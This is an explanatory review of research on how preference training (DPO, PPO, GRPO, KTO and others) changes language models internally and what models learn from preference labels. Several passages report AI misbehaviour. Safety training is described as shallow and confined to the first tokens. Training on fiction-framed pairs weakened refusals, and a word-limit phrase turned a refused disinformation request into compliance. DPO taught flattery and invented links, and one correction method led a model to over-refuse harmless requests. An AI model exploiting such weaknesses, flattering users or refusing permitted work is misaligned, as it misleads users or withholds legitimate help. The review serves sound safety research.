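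A constant shift in an earlier layer can do more, because the layers after it respond differently to different inputs. In the first section's example, a shift of 0.5 along a neuron's key raised the match from −0.2 to 0.3 and switched the neuron on. On another prompt, where the match was −0.9, the same shift would leave it at −0.4 and the neuron would stay off. The network's behaviour now depends on the prompt in a way it didn't before. But the neuron's match already differed between the two prompts before training, and the shift only changed which prompts switch the neuron on. Of the four possible outcomes in the first section, this is the one in which the network triggers existing machinery more often. A constant vector can't connect components that had no connection, or compute a property of the prompt that no later layer computes.

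The high cosines don't distinguish between these possibilities, because they describe only the end of the calculation. A complicated circuit in the middle layers might control when the model is polite but produce an output along a single direction, so its effect would look simple at the final layer.

### Steering vectors trained on preferences

Researchers can also start with a simple change, by training only a constant vector that is added to the model's activations. An older method, contrastive activation addition, makes a steering vector from preference pairs by averaging the difference between the activations on preferred and rejected answers. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, instead learn the vector with a loss like DPO's, a method they call bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO).

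BiPO freezes the network, adds a vector $v$ to the activations at one layer, and adjusts only $v$ to minimise the DPO loss. The implicit reward compares the network with and without the vector. In some training steps, the method adds $-v$ instead and treats the rejected answer as the preferred one. As a result, adding the vector makes a behaviour more likely and subtracting it makes the behaviour less likely.

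In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, such a vector has 4,096 numbers. Cao and colleagues report that a vector trained with BiPO steers behaviour more precisely than an averaged difference, including in cases relevant to safety. The averaged vector reflects how two sets of texts differ, which may include differences that have no effect on what the network writes, whereas BiPO's loss rewards only changes in the probabilities of answers.

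The success of these vectors shows that a constant shift can produce some preferred behaviours, but ordinary DPO may produce them differently because it can change every weight. The vectors are usually added well before the last layer. For example, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) trains refusal vectors with a preference loss at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B. The remaining layers can then make the same vector affect different prompts differently, as in the neuron example.

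Jafari and colleagues designed MetaSteer to avoid this restriction. It uses the DPO loss to train small LoRA updates to the attention layers, so the shift can vary with the text. The training pairs cover many concepts, and the network receives both an instruction and the concept it should express. AxBench tests whether a network can work a given concept into a fluent and relevant answer. On this test, MetaSteer outscored prompting, the best earlier method, in all six models tested. In Llama 3.2 3B, the score rose from 0.97 to 1.62 out of 2. On a test of personality traits, MetaSteer beat the best earlier method in only three of the six models, and only slightly. Neither result shows how much letting the shift vary helped. On AxBench, for example, the best earlier method was a prompt, not a constant vector.

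For each concept, Jafari and colleagues averaged MetaSteer's shifts in the hidden state and measured how closely the average matched the vector from contrastive activation addition. The match varied considerably between concepts, which suggests that how well a single vector describes preference training depends on what the preferences are about. But a low match doesn't rule out some other constant direction, as they acknowledge, and they trained their networks on concepts instead of general judgements of quality. A more direct test would be to train a constant vector and a full network on the same pairs, then compare them on prompts where the preferred behaviour depends on the context.

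## Which layers and words carry the effect, and does the algorithm matter?

Researchers choose the layer at which a steering vector acts, but preference training can change every layer and affect any word of an answer. Researchers have therefore looked for the layers and words where most of its effect arises, and they often identify the middle layers and the first few words of an answer. Others have compared training algorithms to see whether each changes the network's internal representations in a different way.

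### A single layer in a small Llama model

The strongest claim about layers comes from Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*. Chaudhury compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, with the released Instruct version. The test material was 80 human-labelled preference pairs from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, the preference score was

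$$\Delta = \log p(y_w\mid x) - \log p(y_l\mid x),$$

the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Chaudhury ran both networks on the same text, replaced the base network's activations at one layer with the Instruct network's, and recorded how much $\Delta$ rose. Patches in the middle layers raised it most, especially at layer 8, while early and late layers had little effect. Chaudhury concludes that preference training works through a bottleneck in the middle of the network.

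As with any patch of this kind, a peak at layer 8 doesn't show that training changed layer 8 itself. The comparison doesn't isolate preference training either. The paper describes the Instruct version as the product of SFT, but labels the patching results as DPO.

The weak effect in the late layers is also odd. If a patch covers every token, replacing the last layer's activations makes the base network behave almost like the Instruct network, so the effect there should be almost the whole difference between the two. A much larger effect at layer 8 would mean the patched network favors the chosen answers more strongly than the Instruct network does. Part of the effect may then come from mixing two networks that aren't fully compatible.

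The size of the effect raises the same suspicion. A patch at layer 9 raised $\Delta$ by about 160 on average. The agreement among InstructGPT's labellers suggested a reward gap of about 1.6, which DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would reach by shifting $\Delta$ by only 16. Log-probabilities add up over the tokens of an answer, so a patch that disrupts the network lowers the log-probability of a long answer more than that of a short one. It could therefore change $\Delta$ a lot for reasons unrelated to quality.

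In one of two further tests, Chaudhury used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the effect from the distance between the two networks' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, but it was negative (−0.18), so larger differences at that layer went with smaller gains. LASSO also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest, and distances at neighbouring layers are likely to be correlated because the layers share a residual stream.

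The other test rebuilt the patch from only four directions, and the rebuilt patch worked as well as the full one (161.6 against 160.3). Chaudhury takes this as evidence that alignment is low-rank. But the four directions came from the Instruct network's activations rather than from the difference between the two networks. Four numbers per token can hardly hold the content of an answer, so the effect may again be due to disruption. The evidence, from one small model and 80 pairs, is consistent with an important change somewhere in the lower half of the network, but it doesn't support the paper's title.

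### Training only some of the layers

A more direct approach is to train only certain layers and see how well that works. Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) did this in *Hierarchical Alignment*, using DPO on 10,000 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic. They trained LoRA updates to the attention weights in one block of neighbouring layers and froze everything else. They then moved the block through the network, training with three random seeds at each position. The block covered 9 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B and 11 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

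Before training, the DPO loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693, because neither answer has become more or less probable. In Qwen, training the first nine layers (0 to 8) lowered the loss on new pairs only to 0.692, while training layers 13 to 21 lowered it to 0.675. In Llama, the best block was layers 6 to 16, with a loss of 0.656, and the two deepest blocks stayed above 0.681. Three overlapping middle blocks in each model did about equally well, so the effective region is broad. All the improvements are small. A network that gave every chosen answer a 51% chance of being preferred would have a loss of 0.675.

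The position of the trained layers still matters when the number of trainable weights is fixed. Spreading the same number of weights over all the layers, instead of keeping them in the middle block, raised the loss by 0.009 in Qwen and 0.006 in Llama. Giving every layer a full-sized update took about three times as many weights and had no clear advantage over updating only the selected block.

They also took networks with updates in every layer and switched off the updates in all but one third of the layers. The middle third alone kept 77% of the improvement in loss in Qwen and 65% in Llama. The first third kept 16% and 50%, and the last third 29% and 13%. The shares for each model add up to more than 100%, so the effects of the thirds overlap.

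But a lower loss didn't reliably produce better answers. In Llama, two AI judges preferred the version with the thinly spread update, even though its loss was higher than the middle-block version's. Switching off the first third of the fully trained Llama's updates lowered an AI judge's rating by 0.46 on a five-point scale. Switching off the middle third had no clear effect, though removing a slightly different block, layers 9 to 19, lowered the rating by 0.26. The middle layers seem to be the easiest place to reduce DPO's loss, but in Llama the early layers mattered at least as much for the text the network wrote.

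### How late layers depend on early ones

The early layers may matter because later layers rely on their output. Zhou (2026) tested this in *Same Targets, Different Computation* by splitting pairs of base and tuned models at about 60% of their depth and running all four combinations of early and late layers. Zhou took measurements at the first point where the two models would choose different next words after the same text, subtracting the score of the base model's word from the score of the tuned model's word.

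Across five model families with 4 to 32 billion parameters, replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned model's raised this difference by 0.76 when the early layers came from the base model and by 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. These increases multiply the odds of the tuned model's word relative to the base model's word by about 2 and by more than 11, respectively. An experiment that swaps only the late layers of a finished chat model would find a large effect but could miss how much of it depends on changes in the early layers.

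The effect of tuned late layers doesn't always depend on tuned early layers. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned for maths, the late layers raised the difference by 3.43 with the base model's early layers and by 3.28 with their own. In the Tülu 3 models, whose DPO labels came from GPT-4o, this dependence was smallest after SFT and larger at the later stages. Zhou doesn't attribute the increase to DPO, because each checkpoint includes the effects of earlier stages.

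The layers involved also vary with the behaviour. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that tuned models were on average worse than their base models at telling whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. In the two models where Laubrock traced this change, it came from weights in the early layers. Tuning improved judgements about whether negated statements were true, and that improvement came from the middle layers.

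Laubrock also separated the training stages and found that, in most cases, SFT had already changed the model's sensitivity before preference training. Zero sensitivity is chance, and a negative value means that the model had the two kinds of text the wrong way round. On summaries of textbook chapters, OLMo 2's sensitivity fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT and was −0.46 after preference training. One exception was OLMo 3 Instruct on short chat messages, where sensitivity fell from −0.09 after SFT to −0.30 after DPO.

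### The first words of an answer

In 2023, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of base and chat models in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. According to the summary in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), almost all of the difference fell on connecting phrases, stock polite phrases and safety disclaimers, while content words stayed the same. Qi, Panda and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety training changes a model's predictions almost only in the first few tokens of an answer, which they called shallow alignment.

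The tilt formula from the first section predicts such a pattern for some rewards. Applied to a single token $y_t$, it gives

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le t}\big],$$

where the last factor averages over the ways in which the old network might finish the answer. A token becomes more or less likely only if choosing it changes the reward to expect. Suppose that the reward depends only on politeness and that the first word settles whether an answer is polite. The probability of the polite first word then rises from 20% to 65%, as before, but every later word keeps its old probability given that opening. A change confined to the first few words can therefore be exactly what the objective asks for.

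The way networks learn also concentrates changes in the early tokens. Both SFT and DPO push up a chosen token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the base network starts with a refusal 5% of the time, $1-p$ is 0.95 for the first word. Once the refusal has begun, the network may predict the next word with 98% probability, so $1-p$ falls to 0.02. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, SFT and DPO mainly change the early tokens and leave later predictions close to the base model's.

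*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for SFT, RLHF and DPO, partly by arguing that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence all later predictions. This argument is less convincing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a strong gradient from an early token can change the model's predictions anywhere in the answer.

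If these explanations are right, the change should appear wherever the answer is determined, which may not be at the start of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of a request before deciding whether to help. The difference between the model's aligned and unaligned versions was spread across the assessment, peaked near the word that states the decision, and then faded.

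Tuning also affects more than the words on which the tuned and base models differ most. In maths problems, Zhou found the first meaningful word where the tuned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B differed, forced the tuned model to use one word or the other, and let it finish by itself. It solved 74.9% of the problems with its own word and 71.7% with the base model's, so changing that single word had a measurable effect but left most of the tuned model's performance intact.

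### Before the answer begins

The first word of an answer depends on how the network processed the prompt. For each token, a transformer stores two vectors per attention head, a key and a value, which attention uses when processing later tokens. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped these vectors between a fine-tuned model and the original, so that, for example, the fine-tuned model could process the prompt and the original could generate the answer.

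The experiments used three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on 12 narrow tasks with example answers rather than preferences. Habits such as answering in German or refusing every request mostly carried over to the original model, though writing in lowercase reached only about 48% in one of the three. Skills such as extracting records into a structured format mostly did not carry over. These skills required the fine-tuned weights to be active while the model wrote.

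Much of the effect came from a few tokens, particularly those in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) and the chat template. These tokens were identical in every training example, so the network may have learned to store the new behavior there. This fits the earlier finding that many chat-specific features activate on template tokens. But models trained with a higher learning rate or full fine-tuning depended less on the stored vectors. Nobody has yet run this test on a full preference stage.

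### Six ways to train on preferences

Most of the results so far come from DPO or from finished chat models, but developers use several other algorithms. The table describes the six that researchers have compared most closely.

| Algorithm | Training material | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | The network's own answers, scored by a reward model | Answers that score above a learned estimate of the expected reward |
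| GRPO (group relative policy optimization) | Several of the network's own answers per prompt, with scores | Answers that score above the average of their group |
| DPO | Fixed preference pairs | A wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers than in the reference network |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | Fixed preference pairs | A higher average log-probability per token for the chosen answer, by a set margin, with no reference network |
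| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | Fixed preference pairs | Imitating the chosen answer, plus higher odds for it than for the rejected one, with no reference network |
| KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) | Single answers marked good or bad | Good answers that gain probability and bad answers that lose it, measured against a reference point |

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied all six to three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, which a language model had labelled. The researchers subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other and trained a linear probe to tell which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the best layer's probe in percent, followed by the score on MT-Bench, a test of chat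 quality that an AI judge marks out of ten.

| Algorithm | Learning rate | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 84.4 / 6.33 | 89.0 / 7.35 | 76.6 / 4.84 |
| KTO | 0.0000005 | 95.8 / 6.31 | 97.0 / 7.28 | 92.2 / 4.70 |
| GRPO | 0.000001 | 94.6 / 6.36 | 94.8 / 7.35 | 81.8 / 4.69 |
| PPO | 0.000003 | 84.7 / 6.23 | 89.0 / 7.37 | 76.6 / 4.94 |
| SimPO | 0.0000005 | 84.6 / 6.62 | 89.1 / 7.33 | 76.6 / 4.59 |
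| DPO | 0.0000005 | 80.3 / 6.45 | 84.7 / 7.39 | 76.7 / 4.70 |
| ORPO | 0.000005 | 78.6 / 2.12 | 85.4 / 5.41 | 76.9 / 4.70 |

Preferences became easier to read from the activations after KTO and GRPO, and harder after DPO and ORPO in two of the three models. PPO and SimPO made almost no difference. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the algorithms change networks in different ways.

Higher probe accuracy didn't go with better answers. KTO raised probe accuracy by 8 to 16 points, yet its MT-Bench scores were slightly below those of the starting models. SimPO left the probe results unchanged but had the best MT-Bench score among the Llama models. The starting models had already been tuned for chat, and probes could predict preferences from them with 77% to 89% accuracy. The experiment therefore can't show how any of these algorithms first causes a network to represent which answers people prefer.

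### What the comparison can't separate

The KTO result is the most striking and the most doubtful. The researchers apparently tested each network on pairs from its own algorithm's version of UltraFeedback. KTO's version lists answers singly instead of in pairs, so the KTO probe's task may have differed from the others'. KTO also used the same very low learning rate as SimPO, one twentieth of the rate Chen and colleagues used in their layer experiments with the same type of update. SimPO changed almost nothing at this rate, so the 16-point jump after KTO is surprising.

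Sinha and colleagues attribute the jump to KTO's heavier penalty for bad answers, but the settings they list give good and bad answers equal weight.

A difference in the probing data is less likely to explain GRPO's result, because PPO used the same version of the dataset and left probe accuracy unchanged. But PPO had a KL penalty and GRPO had none, so GRPO was freer to move away from the starting model. The gap between their results may be due to the KL penalty rather than an essential difference between the algorithms.

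ORPO cut Llama's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12 and also damaged Qwen. Its learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, which makes any comparison with them unfair. But Chen and colleagues trained with DPO at twice ORPO's rate without such a collapse, so the learning rate alone may not explain the damage. A mistake in the data format or training code could also have caused it. Probe results from a network this badly damaged are little evidence of how ORPO normally works.

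The study's feature analysis has more basic problems. Sinha and colleagues say that their sparse autoencoders had 4,096 features, but they track features numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154, so either the stated size or the numbering must be wrong. They chose each feature because it had the highest average activation, so it may have little to do with preferences. They also report that median feature activation in Qwen fell by 400% after ORPO, but an activation that can't go below zero can fall by at most 100%.

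The researchers measured each network at the layer where its own probe worked best, so their comparison mixes the effect of the algorithm with that of depth. In Llama, the total strength of the active features was 159 after KTO (layer 24), 170 after ORPO (layer 25) and 48 after DPO (layer 13). The paper attributes the difference to the algorithms, although the DPO figure comes from a much earlier layer. In Qwen, the strength was 573 in the starting model and 600 after KTO, both measured at the same layer.

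The crosscoders are no more reliable. Sinha and colleagues use them to argue that DPO rotates features and ORPO weakens them, but about 95% of the crosscoder features were inactive by the end of training. They also acknowledge that they ran no causal tests, so even if the features were sound, they wouldn't show which changes affect the model's answers.

### Stronger pathways in maths models

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared algorithms by looking at connections between layers. They treated every attention and MLP layer as a node, and each layer's contribution to the input of a later one as an edge. If $O$ is the contribution and $H$ is the later layer's whole input, removing the edge changes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by roughly

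$$-\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O\rangle.$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to the input, so this formula estimates the importance of all edges at once, without removing any. The loss here measures how well a model predicts its own answer to a maths problem. The researchers used only problems that the models solved both before and after training.

The study compared four pairs of released models with about 7 billion parameters. In three pairs, the second model had been trained with PPO or GRPO, and the average edge usually became stronger. On the MATH benchmark, using the first 30% of a typical answer, average strength rose by 10% after PPO in a Mistral model and by 4% after GRPO in a DeepSeek model, but fell by 4% after DPO in a Qwen model. The variety of edge strengths also tended to rise after PPO and GRPO, while after DPO it rose or fell depending on the benchmark.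 All three algorithms generally reduced the dominance of a few very strong edges.

Stronger edges don't necessarily mean new pathways have opened. The estimate multiplies a layer's output by a gradient, so a general change in the model's confidence could scale all the edges up or down together. Stronger edges also don't seem necessary for better results. The DPO model's MATH score rose by 6.9 points, about as much as the two GRPO models' scores and more than the PPO model's.

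Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. With PPO and GRPO, the network learns from answers it has just generated, so it explores more ways of solving a problem. DPO learns from stored pairs of answers, although here the developers had refreshed them between rounds.

To test this, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures, which control how random its answers are. The edges became stronger and more varied at a temperature of 0.6 than at 1.0, and final accuracy was higher (51.2% versus 36.5%). This shows that the internal measures and accuracy can rise together, but not that one causes the other. The result also fits the explanation poorly, since the higher temperature produced a wider range of answers but less varied edges.

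### Algorithm, data or task?

The only finding the two comparisons share is that GRPO has a larger effect than DPO on what they measure. Their results for PPO differ, since it strengthened edges in the maths model but barely changed the preference probe results. Whether a method learns from stored or freshly sampled answers can't explain the probe results, because KTO had the largest effect using stored answers, while PPO had almost no effect despite using fresh ones.

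The task and the data also differ. The maths models learned mainly from rewards for correct solutions or correct steps, and each pair began from a different model. The only DPO model was the only one trained from its starting checkpoint, so its weaker changes could come from that checkpoint, its training problems or the algorithm. Sinha and colleagues kept the starting models fixed but varied the learning rate, the penalty and the format of the data. The earlier comparison of repeated DPO runs suggests that random variation could also explain some of the differences.

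To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers would have to start every run from the same checkpoint, use the same prompts and source of labels, stop at the same KL divergence from that checkpoint, and repeat each run with several seeds. They would also have to test all the networks on the same pairs at the same layers.

Zhou ran a controlled experiment of this kind that varied the data, using supervised training instead of preferences. Two copies of a model learned to give the same answers in four formats, with the same algorithm and number of training steps. One copy got ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON, and the other got made-up codes that stood for the same formats. The effect of the late layers depended much more on the tuned early layers in the copy trained with codes, by 5.6 points of score in Qwen3 4B and 4.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. The seven released models that Zhou compared,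 all trained from that same Llama by different methods, differed by only 2.7 points at most.

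## What do networks learn from the labels?

A preference label records which answer a person preferred but not why, so it is hard to predict what a network will learn from it. The chosen answer may be more accurate than the rejected one, and also longer, friendlier and full of bullet points. Training with DPO rewards all of these properties together. Researchers look for what a network might learn by comparing the properties of the chosen and rejected answers in a dataset. They then train a network on the data and check which properties become more common in its answers.

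### What human raters preferred

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets, most of them with human labels. They first looked for how the two answers to a prompt tend to differ, because labels can't reveal a preference about something that never varies. They turned each answer into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model, subtracted one vector from the other, and trained an SAE on the differences. The SAE had only 32 features per dataset, with about four active on a given pair. GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs in which that feature was strong. The researchers kept a description only if it also predicted the feature's values on 300 other pairs.

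They then tested whether each feature predicted the labels, using the regression

$$P(A\text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell),$$

where $z$ is the feature's value for the pair and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ prevents a feature from looking important just because it goes with longer answers. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
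|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| LMArena (votes by users of a chatbot comparison site) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| PRISM (conversations about values and contested topics) | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
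| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment (also about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Anthropic's raters preferred refusals of dangerous requests, while LMArena's users voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else. Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so a network may train on contradictory labels.

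The regression finds correlations, which may not reflect the raters' reasons. About 75% of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the −34. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the losing answers brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. A network could still learn to avoid the subject everywhere, because training reinforces whatever predicts the label. Raters also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. In the same dataset, answers in paragraphs lost heavily to answers with bullet points, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

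These few features predicted the raters' labels with about 67% of a trained reward model's advantage over chance. Some raters also wrote down their reasons, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active on the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The researchers then tried to correct the LMArena data. They took the 1,000 pairs in which the feature for refusing unsafe requests was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of the standard test RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%. Its accuracy on the other parts didn't measurably change. The reward model picked the safe answer 37 percentage points more often, which is reported in the paper's summary as a safety gain of 37%. A chat model trained on the reward model's scores might improve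 by more or less.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* takes the same approach (2026) to the choices of AI judges.

### Predicting the effects of DPO

An embedding model may represent text differently from the network being trained on it, so in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues used features from the network itself. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning on Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data, and trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on its activations. They ran the autoencoder on Dolci's 259,922 machine-labelled preference pairs, of which 259,842 were usable.

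A single SAE feature can be very narrow, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts. This gave 814 clusters. For each pair, they scored a cluster $R$ by

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g\in R}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_g > 0.01] - \mathbf{1}[r_g > 0.01]\Big),$$

where $c_g$ and $r_g$ are the shares of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers on which feature $g$ is active. Each bracket is 1 if the share exceeds 1% and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a cluster has ten features, of which four pass the threshold only in the chosen answer, one passes only in the rejected answer, and five pass in both or neither. The score is then (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3.

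Next, they sorted the pairs into 512 groups by which features were active in either answer, ignoring which answer had won. Sorting by the difference between chosen and rejected answers would have guaranteed large differences in the groups. For each group, they took a cluster's average score inside the group and subtracted its average in the rest of the data. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, the preference specific to that group is 0.2. The subtraction removes effects that run through the whole dataset, such as those caused by chosen answers being longer. They also split the data in half and dropped any result whose direction differed between the halves.

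This global method starts with properties of the answers, while a second, prompt-specific method starts with what the user asks. The second method finds clusters of features that are active on the same prompts, selects the answer pairs whose prompts activate a cluster most strongly, and compares the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. For example, if chosen answers are refusals more often than rejected ones overall, only the second method can show whether the refused requests are dangerous or harmless.

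An overall average can hide a strong pattern in the labels. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) points out that stylistic differences between answers are often specific to one subject, such as the box that marks a final answer in maths. Suppose a style is 20 percentage points more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones for maths questions, and 20 points less common for an equal number of chat questions. The overall difference is zero, but a network that can tell the two subjects apart could still learn to favour the style in maths and avoid it in chat.

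To test their predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the Llama network with DPO, had the SFT and DPO versions answer prompts from Dolci, and measured how the features of the answers changed. The global predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes between clusters ($R^2 = 0.9$). For the prompt-specific predictions, $R^2$ was 0.58.

The researchers expected the second figure to be lower because many prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. So few pairs may barely change the network, and what it learns from the other 99.9% can strengthen or cancel their effect. Small samples probably contribute too, because an average over a few hundred pairs is noisier than one over the whole dataset, and noise lowers $R^2$ even when the effect is real.

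The figure of 0.9 is impressive but easy to overinterpret. The test prompts came from the training set, and the DPO loss directly favours chosen answers over rejected ones, so some agreement is expected. $R^2$ also depends mostly on the clusters that change a lot, so predictions could miss rare behaviours and still score highly. Goodfire, the company that did the research, also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells interpretability tools, and *Predictive Data Debugging* uses the 0.9 to promote the company's Silico platform.

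### Lessons nobody intended

The global method predicted that DPO on Dolci would weaken the network's refusals. In some of the preference pairs, the user presents a dangerous request as fiction, and the chosen answer complies while the rejected one declines. In safety tests across several benchmarks, the Llama network's rate of harmful responses rose as predicted, from 15.7% after SFT to 21.7% after DPO. The network also answered more of the harmless requests that resemble attacks, up from 88.8% to 98.8%, so at least part of the change was a general drop in refusals.

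DPO also increased the use of bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. The prompt-specific method revealed stranger results. The researchers wrote 100 test prompts for each of four behaviours, and the last column shows the most successful attempt to prevent each one.

| Behaviour | After SFT | After DPO | After DPO with the best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links in answers on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
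| Praise for the user in nonsensical physics questions (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Correctly naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Typical elements of a crude genre of fan fiction (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

The pairs suggest how such lessons arise. When users asked for resources on unemployment or discrimination, the chosen answers included official-looking web addresses and the rejected ones often didn't. In one physics pair, the chosen answer told a frustrated user that the complaint was "profoundly valid", while the rejected one only gave a definition. In the benchmark example, both answers named the right dataset, but the chosen one explained at length why it fitted and the rejected one was a single word. A judge or rule that favours detailed answers could produce all these labels without favouring invented links, flattery or knowledge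 of benchmarks.

Ordinary evaluations can miss effects this narrow. On a broad set of sycophancy tests, the SFT network already scored high, and DPO made little difference. The increase in praise appeared only on physics questions that contained made-up equations.

### Four ways to block a lesson

If researchers know which property they don't want, they can remove some of the incentive to learn it. Bhalla and colleagues compared four approaches:

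- **Filtering** removes the pairs, or only the words within them, that express the property.
- **Reward correction** changes how much the loss rewards each pair, depending on how strongly its answers express the property.
- **Steering during training** adds a vector for the property to the network's activations, so that the network doesn't have to learn the property to fit the data. Developers leave the vector out afterwards.
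- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the property, such as a request for heavy use of bold. The network can then attribute the bold text to the instruction, which is absent in normal use.

All four rest on the tilt formula, in which each independent property of an answer contributes its own factor. Reward correction shows the idea most directly. With $s_\theta$ as the implicit reward and $c(y)$ as a measure of how strongly an answer expresses the property, the loss on a pair becomes

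$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)+\lambda\,[c(y_w)-c(y_l)]\big).$$

At the start of training, the implicit rewards of the two answers are equal, so without a correction, the gradient from a pair is scaled by $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If the chosen answer is more flattering by 2 and $\lambda$ is 1, this factor falls to $\sigma(-2)$, or about 0.12, because the flattery already accounts for the label. A negative $\lambda$ raises the factor instead, so the network learns more from the pair.

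The researchers first tried the methods on the odd traits they had planted in the SFT data, such as mentioning goblins. They altered about 5% of the preference pairs to favour the same traits. The trained network mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. The methods substantially reduced the planted traits, although removing individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence.

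Formatting was harder to control precisely. Word-level filtering and reward correction brought it closest to the SFT level with little loss of accuracy, but reducing one habit usually reduced others too. For example, a probe trained to detect bold text seemed to respond to decorative formatting in general. Intervening on individual SAE features was more specific but reduced the habit less, perhaps because the SAE had split "bold" into several features for different contexts. These side effects contradict the assumption that properties contribute independently.

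The results for safety were better. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses and the percentage of harmless requests that the network answered, in that order. The 70-billion-parameter model used Tülu 3's preference data and the others used Dolci. Filtering removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one.

| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward correction |
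|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

The paper favours reward correction, which cut harmful responses the most. But with it, Olmo 3 7B refused almost a fifth of harmless requests, twice as many as after SFT. Filtering looks like the better compromise because it brought every model's harmful responses down to the SFT level or below, while each model still answered more harmless requests than after SFT. With both methods, average accuracy on the capability tests was at most about one percentage point below that of ordinary DPO. For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings, so it may overstate how well both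 methods work.

Inoculation prompts brought no consistent improvement in safety. The results of steering depended on how the researchers applied it. They first pushed activations away from refusal on some chosen answers, so that the network would have to learn to refuse more strongly. This cut harmful responses to 5.9% in Llama 3.1 8B but only from 19.7% to 17.9% in the 70-billion-parameter model. It also made the network's refusal direction less effective for later steering, possibly because the network had learned to work around the intervention. When they instead pushed activations towards refusal on rejected answers, harmful responses in the larger model fell to 8.8%.

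### From a behaviour back to the data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* works backwards from a flaw that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during DPO. Both before and after DPO, the network refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request included the words "no more than 50 words", the SFT version still refused in all 100 attempts, but the DPO version complied in 95% of them.

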